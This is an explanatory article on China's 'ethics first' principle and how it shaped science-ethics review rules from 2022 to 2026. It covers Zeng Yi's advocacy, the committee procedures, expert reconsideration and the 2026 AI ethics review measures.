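# "Ethics first" in Chinese science and AI governance

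## How the principle arose, and how Zeng Yi and others promoted it

"Ethics first" (伦理先行, *lunli xianxing*) is the principle in Chinese science policy that researchers and their employers should deal with a project's ethical risks at the source and throughout the work, instead of waiting until somebody is harmed. In March 2022 the Communist Party and the government made it the first of five requirements for governing the ethics of science and technology. Chinese diplomats have since used the phrase in international talks on artificial intelligence.

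The central text is the *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (the "2022 Opinions"), which the General Offices of the Party's Central Committee and of the State Council, China's cabinet, issued jointly in 2022. It defines science and technology ethics (科技伦理) as the "value concepts and behavioral norms" for scientific research, technology development and similar activities. This is broader than research ethics as a Western medical school would understand it, because it covers company engineers as well as doctors running hospital trials, and dangers to public security or ecosystems as well as harm to study participants.

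### The gene-editing case and the new Commission

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. He wanted to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. Scientists in China and abroad condemned the work. Doctors had safer ways to keep the father's HIV from the children, nobody knew what else the edit might do, and the girls could pass the edit on to their descendants. Provincial investigators reported in January 2019 that He had forged his ethics approval. That December a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan for practising medicine illegally.

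Since 2016 China's health authorities had required an ethics committee to approve biomedical research on human beings before it began. He Jiankui got round this requirement with a forged document, and no authority caught the forgery before the births. The case shows that requiring approval in advance is of limited use if nobody checks the approval.

In July 2019 a Party reform commission under Xi Jinping approved a plan for a National Science and Technology Ethics Commission (国家科技伦理委员会). The timing suggests the new body may have been a response to the He case, though neither the 2022 Opinions nor the earlier draft mentions him. The Ministry of Science and Technology runs the Commission's secretariat. The Commission guides and coordinates, while its member ministries write norms and supervise review in their own fields.

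Ethical guidance for AI developed separately. An expert body, the National Governance Committee for New Generation AI, issued eight broad *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) and then, on 25 September 2021, a longer set of ethical norms (《新一代人工智能伦理规范》). The norms contain six basic requirements, such as human control and the protection of privacy, and 18 specific ones for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. Their stated purpose is to build ethics into the whole life cycle of AI. Developers are to review their own work and strengthen ethics review when collecting data and designing algorithms. The committee attached no penalties and did not require anyone to obtain approval. The text clearly expresses the idea of "ethics first" but does not use the phrase.

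### From the ministry's draft to the final Opinions

The phrase was already in official use by then. On 28 July 2021, a department of the science ministry had published a draft for comment, the *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2021), which listed "Ethics first" as its first requirement. The phrase may well be older. The AI norms issued two months later did not use it, which suggests that it was not yet the standard label.

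The ministry drafted the text, and the two General Offices issued the final version the following March. Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology note that the final title omits the word "Guiding", and they treat this as a loss of authority. The change of issuer seems more important, since the two offices, unlike a ministry department, speak for the Party centre and the cabinet.

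The wording changed too. In the ministry's draft, "ethics first" meant that ethics should "permeate the whole process" of research and development and cover every field of innovation. The idea of acting at the source was missing. The General Offices added it:

- The final clause begins with "governance at the source" (源头治理) and a focus on prevention.
- It keeps the demand to "infuse S&T ethics requirements throughout the entire process" of research and development.
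- It ends with the hope that science and ethics will develop together, "so as to achieve responsible innovation".

This clause does not require a committee to approve a project before it starts, so a laboratory could satisfy its wording with training, good design habits and a watchful manager.

Officials read more into "ethics first". Feng Chujian, a deputy head of the ministry department that had published the draft, told the *People's Daily* that it means preventing risks earlier, and that researchers must assess ethical risks "before conducting research" (Wu Yuehui, *China issues guideline to ensure use of science and technology for good*, 2022). The word "before" is his own interpretation. It is a reasonable one, but the binding language is in Part V of the 2022 Opinions.

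Part V sets out increasingly strict duties. Every scientific or technological activity needs an ethical risk assessment or a review. The English translation requires this "in order to conduct" the activity, which suggests that it must come first. The Chinese text published by Xinhua, the state news agency (开展科技活动应进行科技伦理风险评估或审查), has no word for "before" and could equally mean that carrying out such activities should involve an assessment or review. It also doesn't specify who does the assessing. The rule for work on humans or laboratory animals is much firmer, since an ethics committee must review and approve it. This approval must come first, because the project leader has to keep strictly within its scope. For high-risk activities, the General Offices also required registration and a check by outside experts on the committee's decision, and they told the Commission to draw up a list of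 such activities. An official promised that list within the year; it came out with the 2023 Measures.

In 2022, AI research that involved no human subjects or animals was therefore in the lowest tier unless it counted as high-risk. The duty to have a committee was also narrower than the English translation suggests. In the translation, an institution must set one up if it works in areas such as life sciences, medicine and AI, "or" if its research touches ethically sensitive fields. In the Chinese text, both conditions must hold, so a company with a harmless AI product could reasonably conclude that it needed no committee.

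The final text is also tougher than the draft on committee approval and softer on bans. The draft had required approval only for work with high ethical risks to humans or laboratory animals, and the General Offices extended the requirement to all work involving either. The draft had allowed permanent bans on offenders, but the final version provides only for bans on government-funded work "for a certain period". The other penalties include stopping a project, recovering its funds and cancelling professional qualifications.

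### Requirements for governing, principles for research

The 2022 Opinions set four requirements besides "ethics first". Governance must follow the law, and the state should speed up legislation on the subject; the ministry's draft did not include this requirement. Governance must also be agile, with authorities watching for new risks and adjusting the rules quickly. It must suit national conditions, meaning China's stage of development and its culture. Finally, it must be open to international cooperation, to which China is to contribute "Chinese wisdom and Chinese solutions".

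Agility is slightly at odds with "ethics first", because an agile regulator responds after seeing what a technology does, while a regulator who puts ethics first tries to settle ethical questions at the start. The General Offices did not rank the two principles, and much of the later argument about AI is about how to combine them.

All five requirements cover how officials and institutions should govern. The Opinions also contain five ethical principles that the research itself must respect: human wellbeing, the right to life, fairness and justice, reasonable control of risk, and openness. An ethics committee would apply these to a project. Xinhua's *Sci-tech ethics guideline to effectively prevent risks* (2022) reports that vice-minister Xiangli Bin said experts in science, ethics and law had formed the principles after long study and had incorporated the international consensus.

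Zhai Xiaomei, a bioethicist and member of the national Commission, gave the fullest explanation of the principles at the time, in remarks that Wu reports. She said wellbeing comes first because it is the main force behind technological progress. She tied the right to life to researchers' familiar duties to protect participants' privacy and their right to know and to choose. For animals, she cited reduction, replacement and refinement, the "three Rs" of laboratory practice worldwide. She saw the principles as a "common context for dialogue" with scientists abroad. She also argued that decisions about a highly controversial technology must weigh people's differing ethical convictions as well as the technical risks. On this view, a committee could object to an experiment even if it was safe.

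### Zeng Yi's argument

Zeng Yi argued for applying the "ethics first" principle to AI. He was a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where he directed the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, and he sat on the committee that had issued the 2021 AI norms. His essay *Deep Coordination among Development, Ethics, and Governance of Science and Technology* (2022) appeared in *China Science Daily* on 22 March, two days after the Opinions became public.

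He argues that ethics should be as basic to modern science as scientific principles are, and should apply throughout a technology's life cycle. He gives it both a negative role, warning people what not to do, and a positive one, setting the direction of research.

Medicine and the life sciences had long experience of ethical review, but AI research and development had "no clear review system at different levels", which Zeng called inappropriate. He said institutions working on AI should therefore consider setting up ethics committees "as soon as possible" to review and supervise high-risk areas of application.

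He thought these committees could learn from the life sciences but should not use them as a template, because ethical problems and the ways of governing them differ greatly from field to field. For example, he said that whether low-risk AI work needs full review at this stage "is debatable", and that a filing system might be enough. Under filing, a developer notifies an authority and proceeds without waiting for permission.

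Zeng's proposal was more modest than the slogan suggests. He wanted prior review for high-risk AI and something much lighter for the rest. He offered no test for telling high risk from low, though the scheme depends on one, because a developer who classes his own project as low-risk avoids committee review. AI got its own detailed review procedure only four years later, when the industry ministry and nine other departments issued the 2026 AI Measures, as Yao Yian reports in *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (2026).

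Zeng's influence on the Opinions is hard to judge, and no public document names him as a drafter. *China's Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Development in an Emergent Community of Practice* (2022) plausibly describes a fairly stable group from government, universities and business, led by government officials, that shapes Chinese policy on AI ethics. Zeng was well placed in that group, and part of his work was explaining official policy to a wider public.

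He did so again in November 2022, when China published a position paper on AI ethics. In *China responsible on AI ethical governance* (2022), a column for *China Daily*, he described its vision as "to give priority to ethics" and to make ethics the basis of governance throughout AI's life cycle. This is the closest he comes to the slogan in these writings; the March essay does not contain it. In July 2023 he briefed the UN Security Council on AI. His Paris Peace Forum profile also lists him as a member of the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI and founding director of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

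By February 2026 Zeng's emphasis had shifted to safety. In an interview that China Daily excerpted as *Superintelligence development* (2026), he discussed AI that would surpass people in every respect. He put safety first and said that developers should not lower safeguards for fear of weakening a model. He doubted that current training on human feedback would work on such a system, and hoped for machines that develop their own empathy and moral intuition. On this view, ethical compliance alone is not enough. Review committees would have a smaller role, since they can examine a research plan but can hardly certify the character of an AI that does not yet exist.

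### The phrase in diplomacy

China took the principle abroad within eight months. On 16 November 2022, Li Song, its ambassador for disarmament, presented the *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022) in Geneva at a meeting of the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (Xinhua, 2022). The paper's section on regulation opens with "Governments should give priority to ethics". China also urged governments to make developers strengthen the ethics review of data collection and algorithm development and avoid the premature use of technologies that could have serious consequences. The request for stronger ethics review closely follows the 2021 AI norms.

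At the Security Council in July 2023, Ambassador Zhang Jun named five principles for AI. The first was "putting ethics first" (Zhang 2023, English text). He explained it as keeping AI oriented to people and to good ends, so that it does not become a "runaway wild horse". He added that countries should be free to build governance systems that suit their own conditions. He did not mention review before research when explaining the principle.

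Three months later, the Foreign Ministry issued the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), still China's best-known statement on the subject. The eighth of its eleven points begins "We should put ethics first". The Chinese version has 坚持伦理先行, which adds a verb meaning "uphold" before the four characters used in the 2022 Opinions. Much of the rest of the point repeats the Geneva paper: ethical norms, accountability, clear limits on the powers of those involved, and a prompt answer to ethical concerns at home and abroad. The point also includes a call to "build sci-tech ethical review and regulatory system". The Initiative therefore keeps review as an institution for states to create, but does not specify when a developer must go through it.

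China still uses the Initiative, and its November 2025 contribution to a UN panel on science and technology opens with the Initiative's text. In July 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology helped launch an International AI Ethics Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. China's international message now emphasizes grading risks more than putting ethics first. Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) lists ethical governance throughout the life cycle, risk control by category and tier, and agile mechanisms among the plan's aims, but does not include the phrase "ethics first". According to MLex's *China unveils global AI-ethics plan with tiered-risk framework* (2026), the plan proposes differentiated oversight for newer technologies such as AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, and embodied AI, such as robots.

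### Does early review slow innovation?

The obvious objection to "ethics first" is that it takes time. Committees meet on their own schedule and may not understand a new technique, and competitors elsewhere may not wait. The British scholar David Collingridge described a deeper problem in 1980. Early in a technology's life, society can still steer it easily but knows little about its effects, and by the time the effects are clear, it has become hard to steer. A committee that rules at the outset therefore has to decide when it knows least about the technology's effects.

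Supporters in China often answer concerns about speed with a metaphor. In a 2026 interview for Zhang Fan's *AI与伦理* ("AI and ethics", 2026), Liu Junrong, who heads an institute of humanities and social sciences at Guangzhou Medical University, said that ethics should be the "navigator" (导航器) of technology and not its "brake". This does little to answer those concerns, because requiring ethical approval before work starts still delays it.

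A better reply is to make review proportionate to risk, and Zeng's essay already proposed full review only for dangerous work. Ding Yihao, a professor of Marxism at Northeastern University in Shenyang, argued for the same approach in the *Guangming Daily* in October 2026. In *协同推进全球人工智能伦理治理* ("Jointly advancing the global governance of AI ethics"), he wants ethics review to come first and to be built into every stage from design to updates. He proposes strict market entry rules and periodic ethical re-examination for medicine, finance, education and government services. Lower-risk uses would get model evaluations and safety tests, with room left for innovation. He concedes a good deal to the critics by accepting that full review of everything would be too burdensome.

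Liang Zheng, of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, gives more weight to agility. In Wang Meihua's *当技术挑战伦理，治理如何跟上？* ("When technology challenges ethics, how can governance keep up?", 2026), he recommends that regulators take small, quick steps and, when a new problem appears, first check whether existing tools are enough rather than clamp down at once. But he rejects raising capability first and repairing the damage later, a habit he attributes to some Western companies. He would draw red lines in advance for risks that come from the technology itself, such as loss of control. His model is reproductive gene editing, which is closed off until people understand the consequences.

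In that last case the supporters no longer deny that ethics slows research, but argue that it should. Zeng said in February 2026 that with superintelligence it is better to slow down a bit and lay a solid foundation for safety than to risk an irreversible outcome. The argument is strong where harm is permanent, as it was for the children in the He case, and much weaker for an ordinary software product that its maker can withdraw or correct. None of these writers gives figures for how long review delays a project or how often it prevents harm.

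Liu worries more about quality than speed. He told Zhang that the state has made "ethics first" clear, but that putting it into practice remains difficult. Committees vary widely in competence, and not every member knows every field when projects involve new techniques such as brain-computer interfaces or stem cells. He wants committees that lack the expertise to at least hire an independent adviser. Even after a committee approves a project, the outcome still depends on whether the researchers do what they said they would.

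## The 2023 rules: how an ethics committee reviews a project

The 2022 Opinions called for institutions to put ethics first but left most of the procedure for later. The Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023) set out that procedure. Ten central bodies, including the departments for science, education, industry and health, issued the Measures, which took effect on 1 December 2023. A project that needs review may not start until an ethics committee has approved it. It is often less clear whether a project needs review, and the researchers themselves decide this first.

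### Which projects need review

Article 2 covers all research on people, including surveys, observation and the use of personal data or biological samples, and all work with laboratory animals. It also covers projects that do not directly involve people or animals but may pose ethical risks to life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. Any other project must be reviewed if laws or national rules require it.

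The third category is the main change from 2022, when the General Offices required committee approval only for work on humans or animals and accepted an "assessment or review" for other research. A team designing a microbe for release into farmland would now probably have to apply to a committee, even if its project used no human subjects or laboratory animals.

Under Article 9, researchers assess the ethical risks of their own project, using a method that their committee has written. If they find that the project falls within Article 2, the project leader must apply for review. If they find that it doesn't, the committee may never see it, and no article expressly requires anyone to check that finding. The lack of a required check hardly matters for a drug trial, which obviously involves people, but it matters a great deal in the third category, where researchers who want to go ahead with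 a project judge whether it "may" pose risks.

Researchers also have little guidance on assessing risk. Zhou Weijia, Sun Yue and Zhou Jiyin (2024), in *《科技伦理审查办法（试行）》的解读与实施思考* ("Interpreting and implementing the Measures"), note that risk is hard to quantify and that there are few methods for doing so. They suggest borrowing from the drug regulator's guidance on weighing the benefits and risks of new medicines, but this would be of little use to a software company. Some local governments have narrowed researchers' discretion. Chongqing's science and technology bureau (2024), in its *重庆市科技伦理审查操作规范指引* ("Operating guidelines for ethics review"), lists the management, development, supply and use of AI as a separate category.

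### Who needs a committee

An institution must set up an ethics committee if it works in fields such as life sciences, medicine or AI and its research touches ethically sensitive areas. The official Chinese text of the Measures repeats this sentence word for word from the Opinions, so the duty did not change in 2023. Georgetown's translators put "or" between the two conditions in the Opinions but correctly put "and" in the Measures. *Trial guidelines unveiled to tighten management of sci-tech ethics review* (Jiang, 2023) also reported that institutions in these fields need a committee "if" their research is ethically sensitive.

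Neither document defines "sensitive". The Chinese Academy of Sciences, which runs many of the country's leading laboratories, had already drawn up its own list. It appears in the 2022 rules that the academy's Party group wrote for carrying out the Opinions, *关于加强科技伦理治理的实施意见（试行）*. The list would cover nearly all biology institutes, because it includes any use of laboratory animals, human samples or personal data. It also includes work that could affect people's autonomy or conflict with cultural traditions.

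Article 13 requires an institution that has no committee, or whose committee is not up to the task, to commission another institution's committee in writing to review its projects. The rule also covers researchers who have no employer. The English version refers to a work unit that "has no personnel", but the Chinese (无单位人员) means people who don't belong to any institution. Zhou and colleagues welcome the change, though they say follow-up review of such researchers still needs working out.

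### How the committee decides

The Measures require a committee to have at least seven members, including experts in the relevant science, in ethics and in law. It must include men and women, as well as people from outside the institution, but the Measures set no minimum number of outsiders. The institution provides the committee's staff, offices and money, and also guarantees its independence.

The project leader submits the research plan, the likely risks and how they will be controlled, an emergency plan, the source of funding and a declaration of conflicts of interest. The leader also submits consent forms and explains where any samples, data or animals come from. Committee members then judge whether the project has scientific and social value and whether its risks are reasonable given its benefits. They also review recruitment and consent in research on people, and fairness, transparency,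 reliability and controllability in work on algorithms.

At least five members must attend, and they must represent the different kinds of expertise and background. Outside advisers may speak but not vote. A decision needs the votes of two thirds of the members present, which means four out of five or six, or five out of seven. This applies to refusals as well as approvals, so a three-to-two split produces no decision, and the Measures contain no tie-breaking rule.

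Four votes can also be a small share of a large committee. Hospitals have separate review rules for medical research on people, the National Health Commission's *涉及人的生命科学和医学研究伦理审查办法* (2023). Zhou and colleagues point out that these rules require approval by more than half of all members, so a 15-member committee would need eight votes, while four could be enough under the Measures. They explain the lower threshold as a concession to new committees and small institutions outside medicine. Article 54 of the Measures gives precedence to an industry's special rules if they fit the spirit of the Measures, so hospitals would normally keep the medical threshold.

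The committee can approve a project, approve it with changes, ask for changes and review it again, or refuse it with reasons. It should generally decide within 30 calendar days of accepting the application, though it may extend this in special circumstances. It has no deadline for accepting an application.

An applicant who disagrees with a committee's decision can appeal only to the same committee. The Chinese central government's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews (Draft for Feedback)* (April 2023) made the committee's decision on an appeal final. The ministries dropped this provision from the adopted rules but did not create a higher body to hear appeals. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, however, can take a failed appeal to the Academy's central ethics committee.

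After approving a project, the committee carries out a follow-up review, generally at least every 12 months, and can suspend or stop the work. The project leader must promptly report any change that may have altered the ethical risks. The committee then advises whether to continue or pause the project and orders a new review "when necessary". The draft rules were stricter, because a project that needed a new review could not continue until it passed. The final rules leave more room for work to continue while the committee considers a new risk.

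The rules allow two faster kinds of review. Two committee members can review a minor change to an approved plan, a follow-up where nothing major has changed, or a project whose risks are no greater than those of daily life or a health check. They can approve a case but not refuse it. If either member opposes it or has doubts, or if the two disagree, it goes to a full meeting. In an emergency such as an epidemic, the committee should generally finish its review within 72 hours, with at least one specialist in the field taking part. Article 39 forbids using an emergency as an excuse to avoid review or lower its standards.

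### A brain-implant trial, step by step

The riskiest projects need both committee approval and expert reconsideration, a second review by a panel that a government department convenes. The Measures list seven kinds of project that require this, including growing animals from embryos that contain human stem cells, basic research on altering the genes of human embryos, and certain AI systems. The list also includes clinical studies of invasive brain-computer interfaces, which connect electrodes inside the skull to a computer, for treating neurological or mental illness.

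Suppose a hospital wants to test such an implant in patients with severe depression. Its ethics committee has seven members, and five attend the meeting. They identify the trial as a listed project and hold a preliminary review, in which four must vote in favour. Four is a majority of all seven members, so four votes would also satisfy the medical rules.

The hospital then applies for expert reconsideration to the responsible provincial department or national ministry, which appoints a panel of at least five experts in the relevant science, ethics and law. Nobody from the hospital's committee may sit on the panel. The experts check whether the committee's opinion was lawful and reasonable, taking into account the needs of technological development and conditions in China. They can only approve or disapprove, and they need the votes of two thirds of the whole panel, so an absence has the same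 effect as a vote against approval. The department must generally reply within 30 days of receiving the application. The committee then makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion.

| Stage | Who acts | Votes needed in this example | Usual time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary review | Ethics committee, five members present | 4 of 5 | 30 days from acceptance |
| Expert reconsideration | Government panel of five | 4 of 5 | 30 days from receipt |
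| Final decision | Ethics committee, five members present | 4 of 5 | None |
| Registration | Hospital | No vote | Within 30 days after approval |
| Follow-up review | Ethics committee | 4 of 5, or two reviewers if nothing major has changed | Every 6 months |

The trial therefore needs the support of at least eight people, four on the committee and four on the panel. The two timed stages take up to 60 days if nobody asks for changes or extra time. The full wait is likely to be longer, because there is no deadline for accepting the application or making the final decision. Registration adds no delay, because the hospital files the details on a national platform after approval. The first operation could therefore take place before the trial appears there.

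Under Article 34, the panel is unnecessary if the state already requires official approval for the activity and makes ethical compliance a condition of that approval. A regulation on clinical research into new biomedical technologies, in force since 1 May 2026, could bring some implant trials under this exception.

Zhou and colleagues see expert reconsideration as a shift from institutions deciding for themselves to experts deciding. They doubt that the right projects will reach the panels, because the system relies on researchers and institutions to report listed work. They call this reliance far from sufficient and unrealistic, since some will avoid review and others will miss a case or report it late. They also expect panels to apply uneven standards at first. When they wrote, Sichuan had begun recruiting a pool of experts, and Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Zhejiang and Jiangsu were doing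 similar work.

### Penalties

Article 47 makes it a violation to start work without the required approval, go beyond the approved scope, obtain approval by fraud, or run a listed project without expert reconsideration. The "ethics first" clause of 2022 did not require approval before work starts, but the 2023 rules do, at least for projects within Article 2.

Before the Measures appeared, Cao Xiuying, Wang Xing and Lü Dong (2023) wrote in *科技伦理治理的基本构成与实践思考* ("The components and practice of science ethics governance") that most Chinese ethics rules carried no penalties. They thought this had encouraged violations such as the gene-editing case. The national rules on research misconduct, as revised in August 2022, listed faked and forged approvals as misconduct, so they were easier to apply to a researcher who lied to a committee than to one who never sought approval.

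The Measures set no fines of their own. Authorities must use other laws and rules to punish violators, including committee members who falsify documents, show favouritism or neglect their duties. Anyone who causes damage may also face a civil claim, and a crime leads to prosecution.

The institution where the violation happened investigates first. It knows the people and the project, but it also has a reputation to protect and may want to keep a star researcher. If the institution or its head comes under suspicion, the department above it takes over. If a private company has no such department, the provincial science authority organises the investigation.

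Public funders have more leverage. According to Cao and colleagues, they can stop or recover funding, cancel a project and restrict future applications. A company that pays for its own research has no grant to lose, so these threats are weakest in industry, where much AI work takes place.

### What is known about practice

There appear to be no public national figures for committees registered, projects refused, cases sent for expert reconsideration or people sanctioned. The science ministry should be able to produce some of them, because institutions must register their committees on its platform and report by 31 March each year on the committees' work and on listed projects. For now, the evidence consists of institutional rules, expert opinion, some surveys and individual cases.

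The Chinese Academy of Sciences has the strictest institutional rules, which predate the Measures by almost a year. They explicitly require review before a project begins, and the Academy's funding departments must ask for proof of it at the application stage. An institute without a registered committee may not take on ethically sensitive projects, which gives it a practical reason to comply. Registration lasts only three years. The Academy treats violations, including changing a research plan without review, as research misconduct.

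Other institutions seem to have moved more slowly. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, one of the ten bodies that issued the Measures, did not unveil an academic ethics review committee until July 2026, according to Xinhua. Xinhua did not connect the committee with the Measures, and the academy may have had other arrangements before then.

Zhou and colleagues describe weak ethics review around the time the Measures were introduced. They write that grant deadlines were so tight that many committees rubber-stamped applications, and some projects never got a real review even after winning funds. Most companies and institutes working on AI and other new technologies had no committee, and some avoided creating one although they knew they should. Only a few drug companies had one. Zhou and colleagues give no counts, and they cite a 2021 article for the rubber-stamping, so that complaint describes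 the system the Measures were meant to fix. They also cite a survey covering 11 provinces and province-level regions, which found that institutions valued speed over quality and initial review over follow-up.

More recent comments suggest that these problems persist. Liu Junrong, the medical ethicist who complained in August 2026 about committees' uneven competence, also told Zhang that researchers must follow the approved plan and consent form in practice, not just on paper. He did not say how often they fail to. He was also wary of the push for hospitals to accept one another's reviews, because a leading hospital may be able to manage risks that another cannot. For invasive new technologies, he wants every participating hospital to do at least a simplified review.

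Liu Yao, who runs the research office of a university hospital in Hefei, told Zhang that reviewers have often spent much of their time checking documents. He would let AI catch errors, such as a consent form that mentions 200 participants when the plan is for 20, and leave the ethical judgement to the committee.

In November 2026 the China Society for Science and Technology Ethics held its founding meeting, more than four years after the 2022 Opinions had called for such a body. Liu Yin (2026), in *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理* ("Pooling disciplines to serve the governance of science ethics"), reports that the economist Jiang Xiaojuan told the meeting that the field agrees on principles but lacks action, and that it has no concrete standards for measuring whether anyone meets those principles.

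A death in Shanghai shows how a project can go wrong after a committee has approved it. Qi Zhi (2026) sets out the dates in *前沿生命医学探索必须有伦理刹车* ("Frontier biomedicine must have an ethical brake"), following an investigation by *Science* and Retraction Watch. On 2 January 2025 the ethics committee of Xinhua Hospital approved an experimental gene-editing treatment for a six-year-old girl with a rare developmental disorder, before the animal safety study was finished. On 17 February the study showed moderate to severe liver damage in all four monkeys that had received the same kind of delivery. The girl's family completed the consent process soon afterwards, doctors treated her on 24 March, and she died a week later.

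Qi asks, but does not answer, whether the committee tracked the new evidence and whether the researchers requested a second review. An annual follow-up would have come too late, since the girl died within three months of the approval. Expert reconsideration would probably not have applied, because the high-risk list covers basic research on editing human eggs, sperm and early embryos but not the treatment of a living patient's cells. The remaining safeguards were the duty to report new risks and the hospital committee's own vigilance. Qi doubts that an institution's committee can easily restrain its leading scientists.

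## The 2026 rules for AI and their first months

The 2023 procedure fits a hospital trial better than a software project. Committees must check that algorithms are fair and controllable, but the 2023 Measures give them little guidance on what to look for. The 2026 AI Measures, issued by the industry ministry and nine other departments, are more specific. They are dated 20 March 2026 and took effect that day, but were released on 3 April, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. Most companies therefore first saw them when they were already in force. The Measures contain no transitional rule for projects already under way.

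Much of the general procedure, including the voting rules and the expert panels, carries over from the 2023 Measures. Under Article 35, the 2023 Measures also govern anything the AI Measures leave out. For example, Article 12 requires project leaders to apply for review, but the duty to wait for approval before starting still comes from the 2023 Measures. The AI Measures also omit the phrase "ethics first", although Article 3 repeats the requirement that ethics run through the whole process.

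The AI Measures cover research and development that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. Human dignity was not among the risks named in the 2023 Measures. Its inclusion means the rules could cover a program that imitates a dead relative, for example, even if the program harms nobody's health. As before, the developer is the first to judge whether a project falls within the rules. Low-risk work can still go through a quick review by two committee members, which is more demanding than the simple filing Zeng Yi suggested in 2022.

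### What developers submit and committees examine

The application file has three parts. The first is the project plan, which covers staff, funding, how the algorithm works, where the data come from, how the developers will test the system, what product they expect to make and who will use it. The second is a risk assessment, with plans for monitoring, prevention and emergencies. The third is a signed promise to follow the rules on ethics and research integrity.

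Reviewers then concentrate on six matters:

- Human wellbeing: whether the project's aims help people and sustainable development, alongside the usual test of its value and risks.
- Fairness: whether the choice of training data and the design of the model are reasonable, and whether the developers have guarded against discrimination and "algorithmic exploitation" (算法压榨).
- Control and trustworthiness: whether the system can cope with extreme conditions and interference, and whether users can direct its basic operation and intervene in it.
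- Transparency: whether the developers reasonably disclose the system's purpose, logic and risks, and use effective techniques to make it easier to explain.
- Responsibility: whether logs record enough to trace a fault to its source, and whether the staff are qualified.
- Privacy: whether the developers protect personal data at every stage, from collection to use.

Algorithmic exploitation is probably the least familiar of these concerns outside China. Geopolitechs links it to ride-hailing and food delivery, where software can push drivers and couriers to work faster for the same pay.

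The questions are sensible but lack criteria for a passing answer. A committee must ask whether a model is robust, for instance, but the rules don't specify a test or an acceptable failure rate. Two committees could easily reach opposite decisions on the same file. Article 4 leaves the detail to future technical standards.

Geopolitechs compares the whole system to the regulation of medicines, because reviewers keep checking approved projects and can stop them. The comparison makes the AI rules look stricter than they are, because a new medicine needs a licence from a state regulator, while most AI projects covered by these rules need only the approval of a committee that the developer's employer sets up and pays for.

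### How the final text differs from the draft

The ministries had published a draft for comment in August 2025. CSET, the Georgetown centre that also translated the 2022 Opinions, published an English version of the draft as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026). The final title replaced "management services" with "review and services", but several changes to the text matter more.

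| Subject | August 2025 draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to have a committee | Organisations "with the necessary prerequisites" | Organisations covered by Article 4 of the 2023 Measures |
| Risks to assess | Intended use, misuse and abuse | Expected use |
| Privacy | No separate heading | One of six headings |
| Service centre that reviews a project and also conducts its expert reconsideration | No ban | Banned |
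| Laws named as a basis for penalties | The science and technology progress law | The same law, plus those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information |

Under the draft, whether an organisation needed an ethics committee depended on its means, so a large company with harmless products would have needed one, but a poor start-up doing risky work might not have. Under the final rules it depends on the work, because the 2023 Measures require a committee only for ethically sensitive research. Geopolitechs therefore overstates the requirement in its commentary when it says that all companies developing AI must set one up. The final wording is close to what Zhao Jingwu (2025), a law scholar at Beihang University, recommended in *人工智能科技伦理审查制度的体系化建构* ("Building a systematic ethics review system for AI"), which was to make committees compulsory only for sensitive research. But "sensitive"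 still has no definition, so the duty remains hard to enforce.

The loss of "misuse and abuse" seems a step backwards. Much of the danger of a general-purpose model comes from people who use it in ways its maker never intended, such as fraudsters who want convincing letters. A committee may still ask about such uses, and a careful one will, but a developer can now submit a complete file that discusses only intended uses.

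The longer list of penalty laws partly addresses the earlier worry that a company paying for its own research has no grant to lose. China's personal information law, for instance, allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover in serious cases. But those fines are for mishandling personal data, so a company that skipped ethics review but handled its data properly would probably risk much less.

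### Service centres

A small company without its own committee could borrow another institution's, but that might mean showing its plans to a competitor or to a hospital that knows nothing about software. As an alternative, Article 11 of the AI Measures allows provincial authorities and national ministries to set up service centres within existing organisations to review others' projects and provide training and advice. The centres must have full-time specialist staff and answer to a supervising authority.

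A centre may also run expert reconsideration on a government department's behalf. Under the draft, the same centre could have approved a project and then checked its own approval. The final text rules this out, but a centre may still advise a company on its application and then review that application. The AI Measures do not mention fees. If clients pay, a centre that refuses many projects may lose business to a more lenient one.

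The procedure for centres is also looser, since a centre "may refer to" (可参考) the committee's rules in organising its work but does not have to follow them. An applicant who disagrees with the result has three working days to appeal to the same centre.

### Which AI projects go to an expert panel

Three kinds of AI development require expert reconsideration:

- human-machine systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
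- models, applications and systems able to mobilise public opinion or steer social consciousness;
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings where safety or health is at risk.

All three were already on the 2023 high-risk list, so the AI Measures add no new category. The ministries did not define "strongly" or "highly autonomous". They also did not include a category for models that could help someone attack computer networks or make a biological weapon. Such a model would need a panel only if it fitted one of the existing descriptions. The ministries can change the list at any time.

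Suppose a company of 60 people in Hangzhou wants to build a general chatbot for the public. The chatbot could spread false news or give a suicidal user bad advice, so the project probably falls within the AI Measures. The company has no ethics committee, so it applies to a service centre. Its application describes a language model trained on web pages and human ratings, the company's planned tests for false and harmful answers, and the expected users, including teenagers. The centre asks for a better plan for users in distress, then gives preliminary approval.

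The company must work out whether its chatbot is on the list. The category on public opinion is the most likely to apply. A chatbot that answers millions of questions about the news could influence what people believe, though it is less able than a social network to organise them. The translations differ on whether the category requires all the abilities it names or only one. Geopolitechs joins them with "and", while CSET's translation of the draft list uses "or". The company also has to decide before it knows how many users the chatbot will have. A cautious company would assume that the project is on the list.

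A chatbot could also fall into the other categories, depending on its design. One that adjusts patients' medication without a doctor would probably count as a highly autonomous decision system. A companion chatbot can strongly affect emotions, but it may not fit the human-machine category, because the Chinese term (人机融合) suggests a merging of person and machine and may be meant more for implants than for apps.

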